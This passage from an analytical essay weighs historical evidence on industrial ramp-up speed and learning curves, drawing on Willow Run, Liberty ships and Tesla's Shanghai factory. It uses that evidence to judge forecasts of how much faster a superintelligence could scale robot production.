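A trial order might have revealed these problems sooner. Since 1927 the War Department had wanted to place "educational orders", small contracts that let a company practise making a military product before a war. Congress did not authorise them until 1938, and the aircraft industry opposed giving any to car makers because it saw them as future competitors. Ford, Chrysler and Hudson received educational orders for heavy bombers only in 1941. A planner with foresight could have had Ford learning about aircraft a year or two earlier, but that would have started part of the ramp sooner without shortening the work.

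None of these sources estimates how many months each mistake added, but the dates set a limit. If Ford had made no mistakes after September 1942 and had reached full rate on the day it completed its first bomber, the ramp would still have taken almost 19 months, which is only twice as fast. For the threefold speedup in Alexander's version, Ford would also have had to cut those 19 months to about 12. For a fivefold speedup, Ford would have had to go from the letters of intent to a bomber an hour in 7.4 months. In the actual ramp, it had only just begun to make parts by then.

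Experienced aircraft makers were also slow. In December 1942 General Henry Arnold, who commanded the Army Air Forces, told his staff that the new bomber plants at Tulsa, Fort Worth, Kansas City and Omaha were running at 20% of capacity or less. Their contracts dated from about the same time as Ford's. Tulsa and Fort Worth were waiting for kits from Willow Run, so Ford may have delayed them, but Kansas City and Omaha got their parts elsewhere.

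### Aircraft output across the country

*The Production Record* gives national figures, which measure growth better than those from any single plant. Total weight is more useful than the number of aircraft, because the average aircraft became much larger during the war.

| Year | Military aircraft | Airframe weight (million pounds) | Growth in weight over the previous year | Heavy bombers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
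| 1940 | about 6,000 | 25 | | 61 |
| 1941 | 19,433 | 90 | 3.7 times | 313 |
| 1942 | 47,836 | 315 | 3.5 times | 2,576 |
| 1943 | 85,898 | 759 | 2.4 times | 9,485 |
| 1944 | 96,318 | 1,101 | 1.5 times | 16,045 |

Output by weight grew almost 13-fold between 1940 and 1942, so Kokotajlo's guess of tenfold growth at the start was about right if one allows the full two years. After that, output more than doubled in only one year, not every year as he had supposed. Growth slowed in 1944 partly because the armed forces were cutting their orders.

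Heavy bomber output started from a tiny base, as humanoid robot output would, and grew about 260-fold in four years. This somewhat supports the idea that a small industry can grow faster than the sector around it. But 1942 was the only year in which heavy bomber output grew nearly tenfold, whereas Kokotajlo's baseline has five such years in a row.

American aircraft production had also begun to expand before the country entered the war, because Britain and France ordered thousands of aircraft from 1938 onwards and helped to pay for larger factories. Floor space in aircraft, engine and propeller plants rose from 9.5 million square feet in January 1939 to 25.5 million two years later. *Expansion of Aircraft Production* estimates that the foreign orders brought forward the peak of American output by as much as a year. When Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December 1941, none of the new combat-aircraft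 plants the government had authorised since June 1940 had produced an aircraft. Production relied on the enlarged older plants for most of the first year of the war.

Car makers did less of the final assembly of aircraft than the story of Willow Run suggests. Ford delivered about 6,800 of the roughly 300,000 military aircraft, while eleven established aircraft companies delivered more than three-quarters. Car makers were much more important as suppliers, and made over half of the engines. But they still had to wait for new tools. When Ford prepared to make Pratt & Whitney engines, its existing tools met about a tenth of its needs, and it had to get the rest new. In factories that switched products, workers shut down the line, scrapped the old tools and frames and installed new ones, and output stayed very low until they had learned the new work. A converted car factory would give a robot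 maker a building, a power supply and a workforce, but probably not most of the tooling.

*The Production Record* also gives a rough measure of how much an emergency speeds up the whole process. Six aircraft whose design began before 1939 took an average of four and a quarter years from the start of design to the 500th delivery, excluding the B-17, which went years without a large order. Five whose design began later took about three years. The official history attributes the gain to many causes, chiefly the change from peacetime procedures to an emergency pace. By this measure, war made aircraft development and early production about 1.4 times faster. The two groups contain different kinds of aircraft, so the figure is imprecise, but it is far below three or five.

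Most of the gain came before production started. The ten aircraft with a dated first production model took 6 to 19 months to get from that model to the 500th delivery, typically about a year. The B-29 bomber took 12 months and the A-26 took 14, although both entered production in the second half of 1943, when machine tools were plentiful and materials flowed more smoothly. These dates show no sign that better supply made the ramp-up much faster, though the B-29's unusual complexity may hide an improvement.

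### Machine tools and managers

Machine tools were scarce from 1940 to 1942 because every new arms factory needed them and the companies that made them were small and specialised. The Martin company's bomber plant at Omaha was supposed to have all its machine tools by 1 January 1942, but had only half by then. In the spring of 1941, Ford and three other engine makers were behind on deliveries because they lacked tools. Even an aircraft plant with all its own tools might have to wait for parts from a subcontractor that lacked them.

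Officials took some of the steps a good planner would take. In August 1940, while contracts were still being negotiated, the War Department allowed aircraft companies to buy jigs, dies and other tooling. After Pearl Harbor, the government set up a pool of common machine tools and assigned them to the manufacturers that needed them. *The Production Record* describes the pool as very helpful. The aircraft industry had most of the tools it needed by the end of 1942, and the country had a substantial surplus by the middle of 1943.

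The tool shortage soon turned into a surplus, which suggests that factories did not all need their tools at the same time. In May 1942 Lockheed, Boeing and North American were running some plants only five days a week. Working seven days would have given those plants 40% more hours, if they could have found the workers and materials. A superintelligence that tracked every machine in the country might have used them more fully and ordered fewer. But it could not have shared specialised tools that did not exist yet. *The Production Record* says that no statistic can express how much of the delay in aircraft production came from the tool shortage.

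The shortage of managers is better evidence for the forecasters. The five leading aircraft companies averaged 3,500 employees each at the end of 1938 and more than 100,000 each at the end of 1943. Managers who had known the whole factory floor now had to direct branch plants hundreds of miles away. According to one study quoted in *The Production Record*, the time needed to enlarge management and make it work was among the main limits on the speed of the expansion. Engineers were so scarce that some left to set up their own firms at a large profit. A superintelligence could run as many copies of itself as it had computers for, so it would face neither shortage. How many months this would have saved is unknown, because the same companies were also waiting for tools, aluminium and workers.

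### The feasibility dispute and the Controlled Materials Plan

In January 1942 Roosevelt set targets of 60,000 aircraft for that year and 125,000 for the next. The army, the navy and the merchant fleet also had large programmes, and all of them needed steel, copper and aluminium. If the combined targets exceed the supply of materials, factories start more goods than they can finish, and scarce metal sits in half-built products. HistoryNet's examples of this danger are aircraft without spark plugs and warships without watertight hatches.

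Economists at the War Production Board estimated how much the country could produce. The minutes of the board's Planning Committee list Robert Nathan as its chairman and Simon Kuznets, a pioneer in measuring national income, as the head of its research section. In September 1942 their report went to Donald Nelson, the board's chairman, and to General Brehon Somervell, who ran army supply. Nelson welcomed the report, but it infuriated Somervell. According to HistoryNet, the two sides compromised after two weeks of argument, now known as the feasibility dispute. The military accepted that its targets should not far exceed what the country could make, and Nelson accepted a new system for allocating materials.

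The new system, the Controlled Materials Plan, took partial effect on 1 April 1943 and full effect on 1 July (U.S. Naval Institute, 1943). Every quarter, officials divided the expected supply of steel, copper and aluminium among fourteen "claimant agencies", including the War Department, the Navy Department and the Maritime Commission. Each agency passed its share on to its contractors, who passed it on to their own suppliers. Earlier controls had relied largely on priority ratings, which decided whose order came first but did not keep total orders within the metal available. The plan also left less room for hoarding, because a contractor was supposed to receive metal only when its schedule called for it.

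This is the war's closest thing to a test of planning alone, since the plan itself produced no metal. There was waste for it to remove. In January 1942 Robert Lovett, the War Department's senior official for aviation, protested that the navy was still using aluminium for soda fountains and lockers. Some aircraft companies hoarded metal that others needed. In March Lovett reported that Ford could double its daily output of large aircraft engines if it got enough aluminium. But he was arguing for aircraft production, and the extra metal for Ford would have had to come from another user.

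*The Production Record* concludes that the plan smoothed the flow of materials. After the summer of 1943, a lack of aluminium held back aircraft production only in isolated cases. But the official history attributes part of the improvement to better methods of shaping aluminium, and the government had also paid for a large increase in aluminium capacity. By the end of 1943, supply was so ample that officials cancelled three new plants. The plan's share of this well-documented improvement is therefore unclear.

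The output figures do not isolate the plan's effect either. Military aircraft production reached an annual rate of 29,000 in December 1941, 65,000 in December 1942 and 105,000 in December 1943. It grew 2.2-fold in the year before the plan and 1.6-fold in the year it began. Growth might have slowed even more without the plan. But if the plan caused all of the growth in 1943, it raised output by 60%. The true effect was probably much smaller, because new plants were also coming into full production that year.

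People at the time disagreed about whether materials were the main problem. In March 1943 Charles E. Wilson, who chaired the Aircraft Production Board, told Roosevelt that aircraft production was behind because companies managed it badly, ordered at the wrong times and hoarded supplies. The Army Air Forces replied that the companies lacked materials. A superintelligence could help in either case, since it could help to run the factories as well as allocate the metal. The plan tested only allocation, by human planners using paper forms and quarterly allotments, so it can't set a ceiling on what a much better planner could do.

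An AI system could have done the economists' sums within days of Roosevelt's announcement. A materials plan might then have been in place a year earlier, when shortages were worse. But the army and civilian officials also had to agree on whose programmes to cut, and agencies and contractors then needed months to put the system into operation. Even after it was running, officials underestimated the aluminium needed for B-29s, and in February 1945 the Army Air Forces had to release 1,000 soldiers to work in an aluminium plant in Tennessee.

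### Synthetic rubber

The United States had almost no synthetic rubber production to expand when Japan's conquests in early 1942 cut off most of its natural rubber, which it needed for tyres. The government paid for a new industry, but as Denain and Rivière point out, building it took four years despite the money and the urgency.

Car and aircraft factories were of little use for making synthetic rubber. The main type required chemical plants to make its two ingredients, butadiene and styrene, and more plants to combine them. Tyre makers then had to adapt their processes because it behaved differently from natural rubber. Officials spent part of 1942 arguing over whether to make butadiene from petroleum or grain alcohol. A better planner could have settled that sooner, but would still have had to wait for the plants.

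Despite the long delay, production grew by about 4.65 times a year once it was under way, on Denain and Rivière's figures, compared with 3.7 times for aircraft production in its best year. The four years can't be compared directly with Willow Run's three, because they describe a whole industry, while Willow Run was a single factory with a finished design to copy. The case matters most for components. If robots need a part or material that existing factories can't make in quantity, converting car plants will not remove the wait for a new supplier.

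### Advantages already in the baseline

The wartime ramps had very favourable conditions. The government provided 89% of the $3.84 billion invested in aircraft plants between 1940 and 1945. After Pearl Harbor it ordered builders to work around the clock and paid the extra cost. It sharply cut civilian production, and in April 1942 the War Production Board banned all nonessential construction. A speedup factor that assumed unlimited capital or waived red tape would count these advantages twice.

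The war economy also had idle capacity, which a robot build-up might lack. Millions of Americans were still out of work in 1940 after the Great Depression, and most aircraft plants before the war ran little more than one shift a day. The aircraft industry grew from perhaps 100,000 workers in January 1940 to almost 2.1 million in December 1943. It started hiring before the armed forces expanded, so it had an early choice of workers, and its early orders gave it an advantage in getting machine tools. Robot makers might find workers among people who had lost their jobs to AI, as *AI 2027* supposes. If they had to compete with busy industries for workers and machines, the superintelligence would have to offset that disadvantage, and the speedup over the wartime baseline would be smaller.

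Some of these advantages came late. During the first nine months of Willow Run's ramp, the United States was at peace and car companies were still making cars for the public. A programme with full wartime powers from the first day might have saved some of that time, so a forecaster could assume a slightly shorter ramp.

There was a worse delay before Ford's ramp began. In June 1940 Congress lowered the limit on profits from aircraft contracts from 12% to 8% of cost, and manufacturers refused to sign. Seven weeks after Congress had provided $400 million for 4,000 aircraft, the War Department had contracts for only 33. The dispute lasted until October, when Congress replaced the limit with a tax on excess profits and let companies write off new plants over five years. Governments and companies that agreed on terms in advance would avoid such a delay, but a baseline that starts in February 1941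 already excludes it. The climb to peak production took 46 months from Roosevelt's call for 50,000 aircraft in May 1940, and a fivefold speedup would reduce that to about nine.

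## Liberty ships and the learning curve

Half of Willow Run's ramp came after the first complete bomber, while Ford's workers and managers were still learning to build the aircraft. A superintelligence might shorten that part of a ramp by learning faster. The best-known evidence on how quickly manufacturers learn comes from the American yards that built Liberty ships, the standard cargo ships of the Second World War.

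### From six months to thirty days

German submarines were sinking Britain's freighters by the dozen. In September 1940 a group of British shipbuilders came to the United States with plans and the authority to order sixty new ones, according to Invention & Technology's *The Ships That Broke Hitler’s Blockade*. In 1941 the US Maritime Commission began a far larger programme of its own. Over four years, 16 yards delivered 2,699 Liberty ships, by far the largest production run of any class of ship, as Thompson (1999) recounts in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?*

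Most yards were laid out like a conveyor belt. Steel came in on the landward side and passed through a large prefabrication area, where workers built major sections of the ship. Cranes then lifted the sections onto the ways, the berths where the hull was assembled. Welders did most of this work, and each ship had almost 600,000 feet of welded joints. After a launch, workers typically laid the next keel within 24 hours, while others finished the launched ship at a nearby dock.

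The first ships at each yard took more than six months from keel laying to delivery. By late 1943 a ship took thirty days. Labour productivity rose by an average of 40% a year for three years, so by the end a ship needed a little over a third of the original labour hours.

Building time therefore fell about sixfold, while labour per ship fell less than threefold. A yard can shorten building time by putting more people on a ship at once, which saves no labour. It can also assemble more of the ship before laying the keel, and the measured period doesn't include that work. The sixfold figure probably overstates how much faster the yards became at making a whole ship.

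Even so, the Liberty ships support forecasts of large gains from better organisation. Within about two years, human managers found ways to do heavy physical work several times faster, on a ship of standard design. Output also rose, because each slipway became free sooner. A superintelligence that knew in 1941 what shipbuilders knew in 1943 might have started near the thirty-day pace. It would still have needed the yards, with their cranes and prefabrication areas, though it might not have had to wait for every part of them to be finished. According to Invention & Technology, the builders at Richmond, California, finished some ships before they finished the shipyard.

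### Experience, equipment and the passage of time

For over fifty years, economists attributed these gains to learning by doing, the improvement that comes from repeating a job. The learning curve Todd uses, which falls 20% with each doubling of cumulative output, is known as an 80% curve. *Profit from the Learning Curve* (1964), an article for business managers, describes it in aircraft factories, where the hundredth aircraft took 80% as much labour as the fiftieth.

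The shipyards also got new equipment during those years, and a count of ships can't show whether output rose because workers gained experience or because they had better equipment. Thompson (2001), in the published version of *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?*, added records of investment and ship quality. Accounting for the equipment changed the estimated rate of learning, and part of the rise in productivity came from building ships to a lower quality. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, summarise the result more strongly, writing that labour productivity rose mostly because of the additional equipment. Faster learning would not have made that equipment arrive sooner.

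Yards also gained from experience outside their own Liberty ships. *Learning from Experience and Learning from Others* (Thornton and Thompson, 2001) found that such spillovers may have contributed more to productivity than conventional learning did. The benefit that one yard's experience gave to the others was small, but these benefits could have added up if a yard learned a little from each of the many ships built elsewhere. The data covered 57 types of ship, so some of the spillovers may have come from types other than Liberty ships.

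A superintelligence running every yard could have immediately shared what each yard learned with all the others. If 16 equal yards had learned nothing from one another, full sharing would have given each of them 16 times as much experience. On an 80% curve, that would cut the labour per ship to 41% of what it would otherwise have been. The real gain would have been smaller, because the yards already shared some of what they learned.

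Costs can also fall over time because suppliers improve and useful ideas come from other industries. In most industries, total output grows so steadily that researchers can't separate the effect of experience from the effect of time. Low prices also attract buyers, so falling costs can be a cause of rising production as well as a result of it.

Lafond and colleagues used the war as a natural experiment because the armed forces ordered what the fighting required, largely regardless of price, and because orders rose sharply and later fell. Ford's output of one armoured car, for instance, peaked at 400 a month in September 1943 and had dropped steeply by the following spring, but the labour hours per vehicle kept falling more or less continuously.

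The table gives their main results. The last column shows how much costs fell with each doubling of cumulative output, after allowing for a steady improvement over time.

| Data | Average fall per month | Share due to the passage of time | Fall per doubling of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour hours for aircraft, ships and vehicles | 6.6% | 33% | 14% |
| Unit costs of more than 500 military products | 0.8% | 60% | 4% |
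| Contract prices | 0.8% | 54% | 7% |

*Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (2022), the published version of the paper by Lafond and colleagues, still concludes that experience and the passage of time mattered about equally. The estimate for contract prices is imprecise. The labour figures come overwhelmingly from aircraft, which improved unusually fast. A simpler calculation from those figures, without a time trend, gives the familiar 20% reduction per doubling of cumulative output. Total costs fell much more slowly than labour hours, perhaps because factories were replacing labour with machines. An 80% curve may therefore overstate how fast the total cost of a robot would fall.

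The effect of time could support either side of the argument about superintelligence. If an improvement depends on time passing, making more units sooner would not bring it forward. But if the improvement came from an idea in another industry, a superintelligence might have had that idea at the start.

### A car plant's first weeks

*Toward an Understanding of Learning by Doing* (Levitt, List and Syverson, 2012) uses much more detailed records. It follows nearly 200,000 cars through a major car maker's assembly plant over one year, just after the company had redesigned the car and reorganised the line. The equipment stayed essentially the same all year, so new machines can't explain the improvement.

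In mid-August, when the plant first made more than 100 cars in a week, workers and sensors recorded about 70 defects per car. Eight weeks later there were about 20, and by the end of the year about 10. Each tenfold increase in cumulative production roughly halved the number of defects. Unlike in the wartime data, the passage of time did not reduce defects for a given number of cars made. If anything, they rose slightly.

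Seven weeks after production began, the company added a second shift of new workers, who had spent a week watching the first. From the start, their cars had slightly fewer defects than the first shift's. Levitt and colleagues infer that most of the plant's knowledge was in its equipment and procedures, and much less in the skills of individual workers. They suggest that production experience gives managers an opportunity to find and fix faults, but does not cause improvement by itself. This favours the forecasters, since better managers could presumably learn more from each car. They could also have started with the fifth of assembly stations that accounted for more than 80% of the defects.

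When the plant introduced a second model of the car 17 weeks after the first, the new model had a much higher defect rate, which took four weeks to fall to the first model's level. A third, more specialised model still had about 16 defects per car over the last 12 weeks of the year, compared with about 8 for the other two. Introducing it also temporarily raised defects on the first model by almost 30%. A superintelligence that kept redesigning its robots would have to repeat some of this learning after every change.

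The eight weeks also show how little time faster learning might save in an experienced industry. Cumulative output grew 100-fold in that time. A plant that learned ten times as much from each car would have needed a tenth as many cars to get down to 20 defects. If cumulative output doubled at regular intervals, this would have saved about four weeks, a small part of a ramp that also included redesigning the car, buying equipment and changing the layout of the line. A company making its first humanoid robot would have more to learn, so it could save more time.

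### A one-time gain or a steeper curve

An online discussion of *The Industrial Explosion* covered how a superintelligence's faster learning would change the learning curve. Davidson and Hadshar use learning curves to estimate how the growth of a robot economy would accelerate. As robots become cheaper to make, existing robots can produce new ones faster. They expect the number of robots to double one to five times before its growth rate doubles.

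A commenter with expectations close to those in *AI 2027* argued that a superintelligence should need fewer doublings of production to halve the cost, because it would need fewer experiments and less hands-on experience. One of the authors replied that it might learn ten times as much from each unit, but that this gain would happen once, and costs would then follow the usual curve. For example, if an industry run by people needed 100 billion robots before their number could double every month, one run by a superintelligence would need 10 billion.

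The standard formula for the learning curve is

c = aN^(−b)

where c is the cost of the Nth unit, a is the cost of the first, and b sets the steepness of the curve. On an 80% curve, 2^(−b) = 0.8, so b is about 0.32. Learning ten times as much from each unit replaces N with 10N:

c = a(10N)^(−b) ≈ 0.48 × aN^(−b)

The cost is therefore about 48% of what it would otherwise have been, however many robots the industry has made. Since ten is about 2 to the power of 3.3, the gain equals the gain from 3.3 doublings of cumulative output.

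A steeper curve has a larger b, and its advantage grows with N. The table shows how many doublings it takes to reach a given cost on an 80% curve, with the tenfold gain, and on a curve with twice the b, where each doubling cuts the cost by 36%.

| Target, as a share of the first unit's cost under human learning | Human learning | Ten times as much learned per unit | Curve twice as steep |
|---|---|---|---|
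| One half | 3.1 doublings | 0 | 1.6 |
| One tenth | 10.3 | 7.0 | 5.2 |
| One hundredth | 20.6 | 17.3 | 10.3 |

If cumulative output doubles at regular intervals, the steeper curve halves the wait for every cost target, so it works like a speedup multiplier. The tenfold gain does not, because it saves 3.3 doublings whatever the target. That is 32% of the wait to reach a tenth of the original cost, but only 16% of the wait to reach a hundredth.

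With other patterns of growth, the one-time gain can also act as a multiplier. A factory with steady output would reach any given cost in a tenth of the time, because it would need a tenth as many units. In Davidson and Hadshar's account, cheaper robots also make growth faster. Cutting the cost to 48% would then make the number of robots grow 2.1 times as fast at every stage, if nothing else held it back. To reach a factor of five this way, a superintelligence would have to learn about 150 times as much from each robot as people do.

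The gain is much smaller on a flatter curve. If costs fall by 4% per doubling, as total unit costs did in the wartime data, learning ten times as much per unit saves only 12%. Faster learning also doesn't shorten the construction and tooling that took up much of the first half of Willow Run's ramp.

### Ten-year-olds and rope bridges

The commenter challenged the idea of a one-time gain with a thought experiment in which wealthy parents pay for a group of mediocre ten-year-olds to make robots. If intelligence only moves a producer along the curve, the children's robots would be as good and as cheap at a million a year as Tesla's were at 100,000 a year. That seems absurd. The author thought the children would probably stop improving much earlier, or never make a working robot. Human industry might likewise plateau while a superintelligence kept improving.

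The author objected to a steeper curve because the superintelligence's advantage would have to keep growing. It might learn ten times as much per unit at first and later more than a thousand times as much, with no obvious reason for the change. If b doubles in the formula, a superintelligence learns as much from making N units as people learn from making N². Over the first thousand robots, it would learn on average a thousand times as much from each one as people would, and over the first million, a million times as much.

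The commenter replied that such ratios do occur when engineers get something right the first time. With physics and precise measurements, modern engineers can build a rope bridge that holds on the first attempt, where an ancient culture might have failed a thousand times first. Food scientists can detect a toxin and add a step to remove it, where traditional cooks might have taken thousands of years to find that step.

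Avoiding a thousand failures is worth about ten doublings, which is a huge but one-time gain. The engineers' physics also came from much earlier trial and error in other fields. The car plant shows that even with modern science, engineers do not usually get a complicated product right the first time. Its engineers had made the previous model for more than six years, and the new one still began with 70 defects per car. A superintelligence would presumably do better, but a car or a robot can go wrong in many more ways than a rope bridge.

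A closer industrial parallel is the catalytic cracking plant, which oil refineries use to break heavy oil into lighter products. *Profit from the Learning Curve* reports that in 1955, engineers could match the capacity of the original 1942 plant with a third of the steel and a third of the cost, leaving inflation aside. The article attributes this much more to better designs than to better construction tools. A superintelligence might have found the later design in 1942, but it is unclear how much of that design depended on running the plants built in between.

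Plateaus are the commenter's best argument for a growing advantage, because once people stop improving, any further progress by a superintelligence widens the gap. The commenter gave the example of firewood. Its price probably stayed about the same for hundreds of thousands of years, until industrial logging, even though production grew enormously. The author agreed that costs may level off as a technology nears its limits, and that finding a new approach then takes research. But if people reach a ceiling and a superintelligence does not, the superintelligence may just be continuing along the old curve.

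Plateaus are also easy to misjudge. One refinery's maintenance labour seemed to have levelled off by 1956, but by 1958 it had fallen again, to about its earlier trend line.

Forgetting could produce a plateau, since a factory that loses knowledge as fast as it gains it stops improving. Levitt and colleagues estimate that the car plant may have lost 3% to 7% of its accumulated experience each week. At steady output, its useful experience would then never exceed about 13 to 28 weeks of production, and a system that forgot nothing would increasingly outperform it. But allowing for forgetting barely improved the fit to their data. *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?* (Thompson 2007) found much less forgetting in the shipyards than earlier studies had reported, and possibly none. A perfect memory may therefore help little over the few years of a ramp.

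The two sides ended up closer together. The author accepted that a superintelligence might discover better ways of developing technology, as people did with the scientific method, and might then learn 10,000 times as much per unit. If that happened gradually, it would look like a steeper curve. The author also thought a steeper curve plausible if improvement slows down because people cope badly with complex technology. The usual explanation for the slowdown, however, is that each further improvement takes more work, and that would apply to a superintelligence too.

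### What human factories can settle

Human data mostly favour the one-time gain. *Profit from the Learning Curve* reports that the cost of the first unit varied greatly with the complexity of the product, but that fighters, bombers and transport aircraft all followed curves of about 80%, meaning that costs fell by about 20% with each doubling of cumulative output. The steepness depended on how the labour was split between assembly and machine work. The curve was about 80% when assembly made up three-quarters of the labour, about 85% when the shares were equal, and about 90% when assembly made up only a quarter.

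The article's explanation is that machines don't learn, so a process with fewer people has less capacity for learning. By that logic, a highly automated robot factory would improve slowly. The pattern might not apply to a factory run by a superintelligence, because the system controlling the machines could learn.

The shipyards provide the best evidence for the other side. According to Lafond and colleagues, a 1945 study by Allan Searle found that the rate of improvement varied more between yards than between types of ship in the same yard, which suggests that good management can make the curve steeper. But the yards also had different equipment, and Thompson's results show how easily gains from equipment can be mistaken for learning. Lafond and colleagues also found large differences in steepness among individual products and plants, but part of that variation is statistical noise from short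 records.

The commenter predicted that car companies' curves would also differ in steepness. The author agreed, but expected the differences to disappear over a long enough period, since they could result from companies starting with different amounts of experience. For example, on an 80% curve, a company that has already learned as much as it would from making 100 cars will improve by only 3% between its 10th and 20th car. Between its 1,000th and 2,000th, it will improve by 19%, almost the normal rate. A company with no prior experience would improve by 20% both times.

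A one-time gain can also look like a steeper curve for a while. Suppose people have been making robots for some time when a superintelligence takes over and learns ten times as much from each new robot. Costs would fall as if on a 63% curve over the next three doublings of cumulative output, and the curve would then gradually return to 80%. Someone who measured only those three doublings would wrongly conclude that the superintelligence had made the curve permanently steeper. If it could also learn ten times as much from the existing production records, most of the gain would come at once.

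Comparing industries does not help much either. Davidson and Hadshar list estimates of how many doublings it takes to halve costs, from 0.2 for computer chips to as many as 10 for some chemicals and energy technologies. The commenter used the chip figure as an example of how fast human learning can be. But Davidson and Hadshar explain in a footnote that the source of that figure measures cumulative research spending, not the number of units made. The list also compares different products, while the dispute is about more and less intelligent producers of the same product.

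This evidence supports giving a superintelligence a large head start on the learning curve more than it supports assuming a permanently steeper curve. Sharing between shipyards and the second shift's immediate success both amount to starting further along the curve, and no human case shows better managers keeping a steeper curve over many doublings of cumulative output. But good and bad managers probably differ much less than any human and a superintelligence would, so evidence from human factories can't rule out a steeper curve. It also can't show whether the head start would be tenfold. That figure was the author's intuition, and tests of how efficiently AI systems learn from experiments would check it more directly.

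## Tesla's Shanghai factory and the speed of construction

A company can start further along the learning curve by copying a production line it has already debugged elsewhere. Tesla did this in 2019, when it built a greenfield car factory in Shanghai in less than a year. Denain and Rivière consider the factory one of the better guides to how quickly a robot factory could open, because assembling a car is mechanically closer to assembling a humanoid than most factory work is. They put the time from groundbreaking to trial production at eight months. Tesla's *Q3 2019 Update* (2019) reports that the factory took ten months, from January to October 2019, to be ready for production, and that it was already making complete cars on a trial basis. Nine months is therefore a reasonable middle figure.

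### From the announcement to full production

In May 2018, Tesla signed a non-binding letter of intent to build a factory in Shanghai, according to Caixin Global's *Tesla Gets Green Light for Shanghai Factory* (2018), and it announced the factory in July. In its next letter to shareholders, Tesla (2018) expected the first cars in about three years. The first cars came in less than half that time, so even experienced managers can badly overestimate how long their own factory will take.

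| Period | Length | Work under way |
|---|---|---|
| July 2018 to January 2019 | 6 months | Permits, land, loans and site preparation |
| January to October 2019 | 9 months | Construction, installation and trial production, until the factory was ready |
| October to December 2019 | 2 months | Licensing and testing, until the first deliveries |
| December 2019 to October 2020 | 10 months | Climb to the designed rate for the Model 3 |

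The whole ramp at Tesla's Shanghai factory took about 27 months, compared with 37 at Willow Run. Construction took eight or nine months, about a third of the total, so a forecaster who applies the speedup factor only to construction time leaves out the rest of the ramp. The groundbreaking and delivery dates come from Shanghai Municipal Government's *Tesla's Shanghai Gigafactory marks 3m vehicle production milestone* (2024), and the designed rate comes from Tesla's *Form 8-K* (2020).

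During the last ten months, the factory closed for Covid-19 and Tesla raised its target. Tesla had planned the first phase for 150,000 cars a year, but by October 2020 the factory had the capacity for 250,000. InsideEVs' *Tesla Production Sites By Model Assignment, Capacity* (2020) reported in April that the factory could make 3,000 cars a week, enough to meet the original target of 150,000 a year. By that measure, the ramp took 21 months.

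Local officials and banks helped Tesla. The public consultation on the environmental impact opened in late October 2018 and was due to last only ten working days, according to Internet-in-a-Box's *Gigafactory Shanghai*, a copy of an encyclopedia article. The construction permit allowed work to begin after 29 December. Caixin Global's *Tesla Charges Into China* (2019) quotes a Shanghai official as saying that banks were "competing to provide loans", and Fortune's *Tesla Secures $521 Million in Chinese Loans for Shanghai Production Plant* (2019) reports that Tesla had secured up to $521 million by March 2019. Caixin Global's *China Greases Tesla's Wheels Even as California Keeps on the Brakes* (2020) notes that the big state-owned banks often lend in line with government priorities. The factory therefore had much the same official support and easy access to funding as the wartime plants.

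Builders worked day and night, putting up columns and roofing in some areas while trucks apparently carried excavated soil away from others, according to Teslarati's *Tesla's Gigafactory 3 buildout hits overdrive as China's workforce mobilizes 24/7*. Tesla started moving machinery in during the second quarter of 2019, within six months of groundbreaking. In September the main building was almost finished, but workers were still building the battery workshop and the electrical substation, according to InsideEVs' *Tesla Gigafactory 3 Construction Progress September 20, 2019* (2019). The factory didn't start making battery packs until late December, so its first cars presumably used packs from elsewhere.

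Suppliers prepared at the same time. Pandaily's *Tesla Shanghai Factory Ready for Production* reported that LG Chem had begun mass-producing battery cells for the cars and that the glassmaker Saint-Gobain had started trial production at a new Shanghai plant. Tesla's managers had therefore already overlapped many steps, which leaves a superintelligence less to gain.

Reports of a faster schedule are hard to reconcile with these dates. BloombergQuint's *Elon Musk Set Up His Shanghai Gigafactory in Record Time* repeats a state news agency's figure of 168 working days from permits to the electricity connection, and calls this about six months. But the first power line opened in October, more than nine months after the construction permit took effect, so the count probably starts from a later permit.

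### The Model 3 in California

Tesla had spent the two previous years learning to make the same car in California. It delivered its first Model 3s in July 2017 and planned to make 5,000 a week by December. Fortune's *Tesla Reports Its Biggest-Ever Quarterly Loss* (2017) reported that Tesla made 260 in the third quarter, instead of the 1,500 it had forecast.

At first, the worst bottleneck was an automated line in Nevada that packaged battery cells into modules. The line had four zones, and outside suppliers had handled key parts of the first two. Tesla (2017) wrote in its letter for that quarter that its own engineers had to take over those zones and redesign much of them. By then, the paint shop and the stamping presses had reached more than 1,000 cars a week in short bursts, while body welding and final assembly had reached about 500.

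By April 2018 Tesla was making 2,270 cars a week, after stopping production several times to fix faults. Tesla (2018) admitted that "we made a mistake by adding too much automation too quickly". It made some automated steps manual or partly manual, including parts of the battery module line and of the system that moved materials around the factory.

Final assembly was the next problem. The main line relied on hundreds of robotic lifters to bring parts to the cars, and the lifters broke down too often. Tesla built a simpler second line alongside it, similar to the one for its older models, and reached 5,000 cars a week at the end of June. Reaching that rate took about a year instead of the roughly five months planned.

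A superintelligence might have avoided much of this. It could have simulated the lifters, checked the suppliers' designs and chosen a simpler line from the start. If production had risen as planned, the ramp would have been a little over twice as fast. But Tesla's plan assumed that the line would work almost immediately, and the faults appeared one after another. While a shortage of battery modules kept output low, engineers had less chance to see how final assembly would work at full speed. A better planner could have tested each part of the line separately with stockpiled components, though it would have needed those components first.

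Tesla (2019) described the Shanghai factory as a second-generation Model 3 line, built on a platform that had taken years to develop. Tesla expected the line to cost at least 50% less per unit of capacity than its American equivalents, and it ended up costing about 65% less. Tesla's *Q4 and FY2019 Update* (2020) attributes Shanghai's faster pace to lessons from launching the car in the United States.

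The benefit of copying a working line was clearest after the building was up. In early January 2020, less than three months after declaring the factory ready for production, Tesla (2020) reported that it had demonstrated a rate of more than 3,000 cars a week, excluding battery packs. The Californian line had not reached that rate nine months after its first deliveries. The comparison overstates Shanghai's lead, because the factory had made just under 1,000 saleable cars in total and can't have sustained that rate for long. Still, copying the line seems to have saved many months.

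The first mass-production line for a capable humanoid robot would be more like Tesla's line in California than the one in Shanghai, because no company would have a working line to copy. Later factories could copy the first, as Shanghai did. Shanghai's construction time is therefore better evidence of how fast a robot industry could expand than of how long it would take to reach its first large output. A superintelligence might shorten that first stage by finding most of the faults in simulation, but Tesla's troubles show that there would be many to find.

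### Why factories take longer in the West

Denain and Rivière estimate that building a new factory in China takes 6 to 9 months if cost is not a constraint, though 10 to 12 months is more common. They expect it to take two years or more in most Western countries. The best Chinese projects are therefore about three to four times faster than typical Western ones, without any superintelligence. Permits, labour, distance to suppliers and management could all contribute to the gap.

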